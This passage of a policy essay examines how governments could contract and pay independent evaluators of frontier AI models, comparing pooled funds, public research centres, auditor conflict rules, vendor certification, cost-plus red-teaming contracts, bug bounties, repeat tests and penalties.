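In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues proposed a pooled fund that the law would require AI companies to pay into. Companies whose models take more work to check would pay more. An oversight body would decide which organisations are qualified to evaluate, and a separately governed administrator would choose and pay an evaluator for each job. Evaluators would compete by submitting test plans, and the administrator would compare prices only among plans that were good enough. A developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but could not pick a more lenient one.

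The administrator would pay when the evaluator reaches milestones, such as delivering evidence that others can inspect, and would not need to see the findings. Part of the fund would be set aside for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

The main aim is to keep evaluators from being lenient to win repeat business. Judging bidders' plans before their prices should also discourage them from bidding low and testing little. The cost would be modest for the largest developers. If six of them each released six models a year and each evaluation cost $5 million, the fund would need $180 million a year, or $30 million from each developer. Anthropic took in $30 million about every four hours in the third quarter of 2026.

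But the fund gives evaluators a reason to please its administrator. If a government packed the administrator's committee with its allies, every evaluator in the country would have a reason to please that government. To counter this, Kalkar and colleagues propose fixed terms, published rules, outside approval of the budget and yearly audits, which should make favouritism easier to spot. They admit that political conflicts of interest are harder to identify and contain than financial ones.

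The fund also needs a new law, because recent ones are not strong enough. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets developers avoid outside evaluation. An agency that pays for an evaluation itself can copy the fund's central idea without a new law. A health department that relies on Claude, for example, can ask another agency to choose the evaluator and decide whether to rehire it.

### Public research centres as evaluators

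*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Mingyan Liu, proposes that federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) do the testing. The National Security Agency (NSA), which decides whether Executive Order 14409 covers a model, also helps write the classified tests behind that decision. Liu wants to separate these jobs. The government would still write the tests, but the Pentagon would assign each model to a centre such as MITRE or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The developer would give the centre access to the model. For each threshold, the centre would report that the model had exceeded it, that it had fallen short, or that the tests were inconclusive. The NSA's director would still make the final decision.

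This resembles how the US government approves cloud computing services. Accredited assessors examine a service's security, and officials decide whether to accept the risk.

These centres can't take developers' money, so they have no reason to go easy on a developer to keep its business. They also have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, which reprints the memo, suggests budgeting $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. Even $20 million is twice what Congress allowed the government's AI testing centre for 2024.

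The centres would have some stake in the result, contrary to Liu's conclusion, because they depend on the Pentagon, which wants the technology. The Pentagon was already rolling out frontier models tuned for military use (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). An NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). An official eager to use a model may want a report that it is safe. But the government can ask for early access only to covered models, so an official who wants that access may prefer a report that the model is dangerous. A centre that wants to please its sponsor could therefore err in either direction.

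Secrecy makes either error harder to catch. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* criticizes the order for requiring no unclassified summary for Congress and giving GAO no role. Sending each centre's report to the relevant committees of Congress when it goes to the NSA would help, as it does with reports from the Pentagon's independent test office.

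A different sponsor might also help. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes an FFRDC for AI under the Commerce Department, which doesn't conduct military or intelligence operations. But the laboratory would also support export promotion, so the department would have a reason to welcome favourable results for American models. Neither sponsor is neutral, but a centre that receives no money from developers is still a better choice for classified tests than a company that hopes to work for them.

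### Conflict rules for professional auditors

Private auditors will do much of the evaluation work even if these proposals are not adopted, because six large developers have already promised to hire them. Brundage and colleagues want such auditors to follow rules like those in financial auditing. An audit firm would keep its audits strictly separate from consulting, avoid depending heavily on one client and disclose its financial ties. The lead auditor would own no shares in the developer, and people moving between the developer and the auditor would face a cooling-off period.

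A scandal at the accounting firm KPMG shows why cooling-off periods matter. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the US audit regulator planned to inspect, partly from former regulator employees the firm had hired. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and over cheating on internal exams. An AI evaluator that hired from the team checking its work could learn which tests that team planned to repeat.

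In AI, these rules are hard to satisfy all at once. In other fields, a firm can typically earn no more than 10 or 15 percent of its annual fees from one client, so it needs at least ten or seven clients respectively. Only six companies signed the White House accord. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit. A large consultancy meets the limit easily because it has thousands of other clients, but it is also more likely to sell a developer's products or advise the developer on something else. A contract that limited only income would therefore favour the firms whose other services most need limiting.

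Strict cooling-off periods could also exclude many of the people who understand frontier models. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees of a developer do narrow technical tasks under an independent lead auditor. That seems a reasonable compromise if the lead auditor signs the findings and the report names the former employees.

These rules don't remove the pressure on an auditor that hopes the developer will hire it again, and Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors. Insurers could pay instead, since they lose money if an auditor misses a danger. But an insurer loses nothing beyond its policy limit, so it has little reason to pay for tests for catastrophic dangers.

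### Certification by the vendor

*The New Iron Triangle*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), instead proposes a model based on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. ARI thinks the Pentagon is sacrificing the reliability of military AI for speed and capability. It wants Congress to require a vendor certification of reliability testing before the armed forces put an AI system into operation.

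The requirement would stop impatient officials from skipping the tests to get a model sooner. ARI does not estimate the cost, but vendors would presumably include it in their prices. ARI argues that early testing can save time by catching faults before they become expensive. It cites Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that put developers and security staff on one team and delivered war-planning software within months.

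The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of relying on a manufacturer's own staff, even under aviation's detailed design rules. A vendor that can choose its own tests and pass mark can usually certify something. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a more modest proposal from October to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

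A vendor's certificate would be most useful if it covered only facts, like the cost data that arms makers have to certify. The vendor could certify which version it tested, which tests it ran, and that it handed over every result. The agency would decide whether those results were good enough. If the vendor hid a bad result, an investigator could prove that the certificate was false, which would be harder to do with an opinion such as "this model is safe".

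Getting every result matters because a developer can keep trying until it gets lucky. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites Meta's private testing of 27 model variants on a public leaderboard before it released Llama 4. If N variants are equally good and their scores differ only by luck, the best will beat the average by roughly

σ × √(2 ln N)

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. For 27 variants this gives 2.6 standard deviations. The formula runs high for small numbers, and the true figure for scores on a bell curve is about 2, which could still turn a mediocre model into an apparent leader.

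### Matching the contract to the task

The right kind of contract depends on how well the agency can predict the work and check that the evaluator did it. *FAR Overhaul* tells officials to use a fixed price when the risk is minimal or reasonably predictable. They can also fix the price of part of a contract and reimburse costs for the rest.

A fixed price suits a repeatable test. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the risks of using AI in chemistry. Once a test like this exists, running it on another model should cost about the same each time. The agency can also have someone else rerun it, so an evaluator that skips half the questions risks getting caught.

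But a standard test covers only the dangers its designers thought of. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) makes this point about fixed lists of harms and reports that English tests of a current open-weight model missed harmful responses it gave to prompts in other languages. Finding such gaps takes open-ended red-teaming, and nobody can say beforehand how long that will take.

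Suppose an evaluator agrees to a $1 million contract to search a model for unknown dangers. Under a fixed price, it can stop after spending $700,000 and keep the rest, and officials can't tell whether it stopped because there was nothing left to find. On cost-plus terms, the government keeps the unspent $300,000, so the evaluator gains nothing by stopping early. It can also follow an unexpected lead without renegotiating the price, which is the advantage Bajari and Tadelis saw in cost-plus contracts for complex work.

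Cost-plus is therefore defensible for this kind of search, though the evaluator could still drag it out. The agency can limit that risk by approving the work in six-week blocks, each with a cost ceiling. It should set one fee for the whole search, because a separate fee for each block would reward the evaluator for extending the search. At the end of a block, officials could compare its log with those from earlier blocks. If a team found eight new flaws in the first block, five in the second and one in the third, a fourth block may not be worth paying for.

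However, the team may have run out of ideas before finding all the flaws. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), red-teaming results depend on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack it makes and whether the model can use tools. If the remaining danger is serious, the agency should give the next block to a different team.

| Task | Suitable contract | Main safeguard |
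|---|---|---|
| Run an existing test on a new model | Fixed price per run | Someone else repeats some runs |
| Search for unknown dangers | Cost plus one fixed fee | Short blocks with a ceiling |
| Investigate a suspicious result | Cost-plus, from a reserve | An outside expert approves the plan |
| Check that a fix worked | Fixed price | The evaluator adds new variations of the attack |

If evaluators working on cost-plus terms find a danger one year, the government can pay a fixed price to test for it the next. *FAR Overhaul* already tells officials not to keep repaying costs once experience allows firmer prices. For most contracts that aren't fixed-price, officials must also record how they plan to move towards fixed prices.

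New tests are a harder case, because the government wants good ones but doesn't want to pay for needless refinement. The Hoover Institution suggests a way of buying drones that might help. The government would set modest minimum requirements and promise to buy a certain number of any drone that met them, at a fixed price. An agency could similarly promise to pay $100,000 for each of 20 runs of any new test that caught at least 60 percent of the flaws the agency had planted in a model. Evaluators might design tests that catch only planted flaws, so the agency would have to keep those flaws secret and change them often.

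### Bonuses for verified flaws

Under a fixed-price contract, an evaluator must pay to investigate its own hunches. If an investigation costs $100,000 and has a 5 percent chance of finding a serious flaw, the evaluator breaks even on average only if finding the flaw earns it $2 million. The government can fund such searches by paying bonuses for serious flaws, without reimbursing every evaluator's costs.

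*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened when Google raised its rewards for security flaws in July 2024. The maximum for the most important targets rose from $31,337 to $101,010. Over the next six months, Google received an average of 4.7 exceptionally good reports a month, up from 1.5, while two Google programmes with unchanged rewards saw no significant change. The number of new researchers did not rise much, but a few of them were unusually productive. The total number of flaws found rose 37 percent, though it is less clear that the higher rewards caused this.

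This is encouraging evidence that money can direct experts towards important flaws, but it comes from ordinary software, where reviewers can usually confirm that an attack works. It also dates from just before AI tools flooded such programmes with bad reports. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites one platform whose queue grew by 334 percent in three weeks. The software project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 after a similar flood.

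Platforms have responded by demanding deposits or a working demonstration of each flaw. In Oyama and colleagues' model, these rules drive away some honest researchers but don't affect attackers, who never file reports. If a company keeps its rewards the same, it gains from the rules only when handling reports is expensive enough. Demonstrating some AI flaws is also dangerous, since an agency can't safely ask a stranger to prove that a model's nerve agent recipe works.

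Kalkar and colleagues oppose paying evaluators more for finding more failures. An evaluator with such a bonus could exaggerate minor flaws or report one flaw as five. An agency can avoid most of this by paying its main evaluator the same whatever it finds and offering bonuses to a small group of vetted outsiders. Anthropic's safety bounty is already open only to invited researchers, according to *FLARE-AI* (2026). A panel with no share in the bonuses could check each reported flaw and pay once for each underlying cause.

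Bonuses do little to make evaluators report honestly. In the earlier example, an evaluator that reported a serious flaw could expect to lose $10 million in future profit, so a $500,000 bonus would rarely persuade it to report the flaw.

### Repeat tests and penalties

Repeating tests checks an evaluator's honesty more directly. If a second team repeated a random 20 percent of the tests, it would have a 20 percent chance of picking a single falsified one. The chance of picking at least one rises to about 49 percent if three results are false and 89 percent if ten are. Random checks are therefore likely to catch routine cheating but would probably miss an evaluator that hides a single decisive result, so the second team should also repeat every test that could change the verdict.

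A disagreement between the teams doesn't prove that anyone cheated. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) kept the attacks and the model's answers the same and changed only the automated evaluator that judged whether each attack had worked. The evaluators' results differed in 22 of 25 attack categories. The second team should therefore rescore the original answers before rerunning the test. If the scores differ, the problem may be the scoring. If the scores match but the rerun produces very different answers, the second team should check whether the developer changed the model, then whether the first team misreported its results.

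Repeat tests also make penalties affordable. In the earlier example, an evaluator caught lying had to lose $50 million in total. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) assumes that a liar who gets caught also forfeits the gain from lying, here $10 million, so the penalty would be $40 million. If repeat tests raise the chance of exposure from 20 to 80 percent, the required loss falls to $12.5 million and the penalty to $2.5 million. A small evaluator could cover that penalty if the agency held back part of its fee and an insurer guaranteed the rest.

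The contract should penalize evaluators for false statements about what they did or saw, not for flaws they honestly missed. Penalizing missed flaws might lead careful evaluators to refuse the hardest models. To stop evaluators from avoiding the penalty by not looking, the contract also needs a minimum list of places to search and a second team that is free to search elsewhere.

### An independent estimate of risk

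The Pentagon's independent cost estimates come from people who don't gain from starting a weapon programme. An agency could request a similar estimate of an AI model's risk from an office that neither wants to use the model nor sells tests. Before testing began, the office would record how likely the model was to have a serious flaw and what share of such flaws the planned tests should catch. If the agency later approved the model on a more optimistic view, it would have to explain why in writing, which would make it harder to lower the pass mark after a bad result.

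A few analysts could do this fairly cheaply, but their figures might be little better than guesses. Cost estimators can compare their forecasts with the final bills, whereas serious AI accidents may be too rare to show whether a risk estimate was right. The office should therefore also forecast things it can check within months, such as how many planted flaws the evaluator will find or how many new flaws users will report in the first 90 days.

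Two teams working separately also make it possible to estimate how many flaws both have missed, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If one team finds a flaws, the other finds b, and c of them are the same, the total is roughly

a × b/c

Suppose one team finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10. If six flaws were found by both, the estimated total is 20. The teams have found 16 different flaws, so about four remain. If only two were found by both, the estimated total is 60, and about 40 remain. The estimate assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and that the teams search independently. Teams that use the same methods will find many of the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low. A large overlap therefore shouldn't be taken as reassurance, though a small one is still a useful warning.

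### One contract that combines them

In this hypothetical example, a civilian agency wants to use a new model for work with sensitive records. The amounts below are invented to show how the parts could fit together.

| Work | Contract | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tests by the main evaluator | Fixed price | $2 million |
| Open-ended red-teaming by the main evaluator | Cost plus one fixed fee, in six-week blocks | Up to $4 million |
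| Repeat tests and a separate search by a second team | Fixed price | $1.5 million |
| Bonuses for vetted outsiders | Paid for each verified flaw | Up to $1 million |
| Independent estimate of risk | Done by another government office | $0.5 million |

The checks account for $3 million of the $9 million total. The second team has a fixed price because most of its work is repetition, and the agency can limit the team's separate search to a set number of weeks. The cost-plus part is too small to need the agency head's approval, even if officials decide that it doesn't count as research.

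The agency would first write down what it needs to know and what result would disqualify the model. A second agency would choose both evaluation teams, judging their plans before their prices, and would later decide whether to hire them again. Neither team could have sold other services to the developer in the previous two years, and both would disclose how much of their income came from the developer or the first agency.

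The agency would also buy the model only if the developer gave evaluators access to it. The developer would supply a fixed version, certify that it had handed over all its relevant test results, and answer the evaluators' questions within a week. If it withheld something important without good reason, the evaluators would report that they lacked enough evidence, and the agency would treat the model as not having passed. Brundage and colleagues recommend rules like these, as do Kalkar and colleagues, so that a developer can't pass by withholding information.

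The main evaluator would receive the same pay whether its findings were good or bad. The agency would hold back $500,000 for a year, and an insurer would guarantee another $2 million in case the evaluator knowingly made a false report. The agency would also keep a secure copy of the tests so that a new evaluator could run them on the next model. Evaluators would probably charge more for sharing their tests, but the agency would depend on them much less later.

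Both teams would send their reports to the agency and its inspector general on the same day. The agency would publish a summary with dangerous details removed. Any certificate would name the version tested and lapse when the developer significantly changed it.

Evaluation would need to be fast because developers replace their models often. The second team could start a week after the first, and the agency could allow limited use once the standard tests and the first block of red-teaming were finished. Later blocks would continue while staff used the model. Officials would need to be willing to withdraw it after a bad result, which would be easier if they had kept a second model available.

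Nobody knows whether these terms would be worth an extra $3 million per model. An agency that buys 20 evaluations a year could find out by randomly assigning ten to the full contract and ten to an ordinary fixed-price contract. A third team could then plant the same kinds of flaws in all 20 models and count how many appeared in the final reports. With so few models, the comparison would detect only a large difference, but it would probably detect an improvement as big as Gujarat's.
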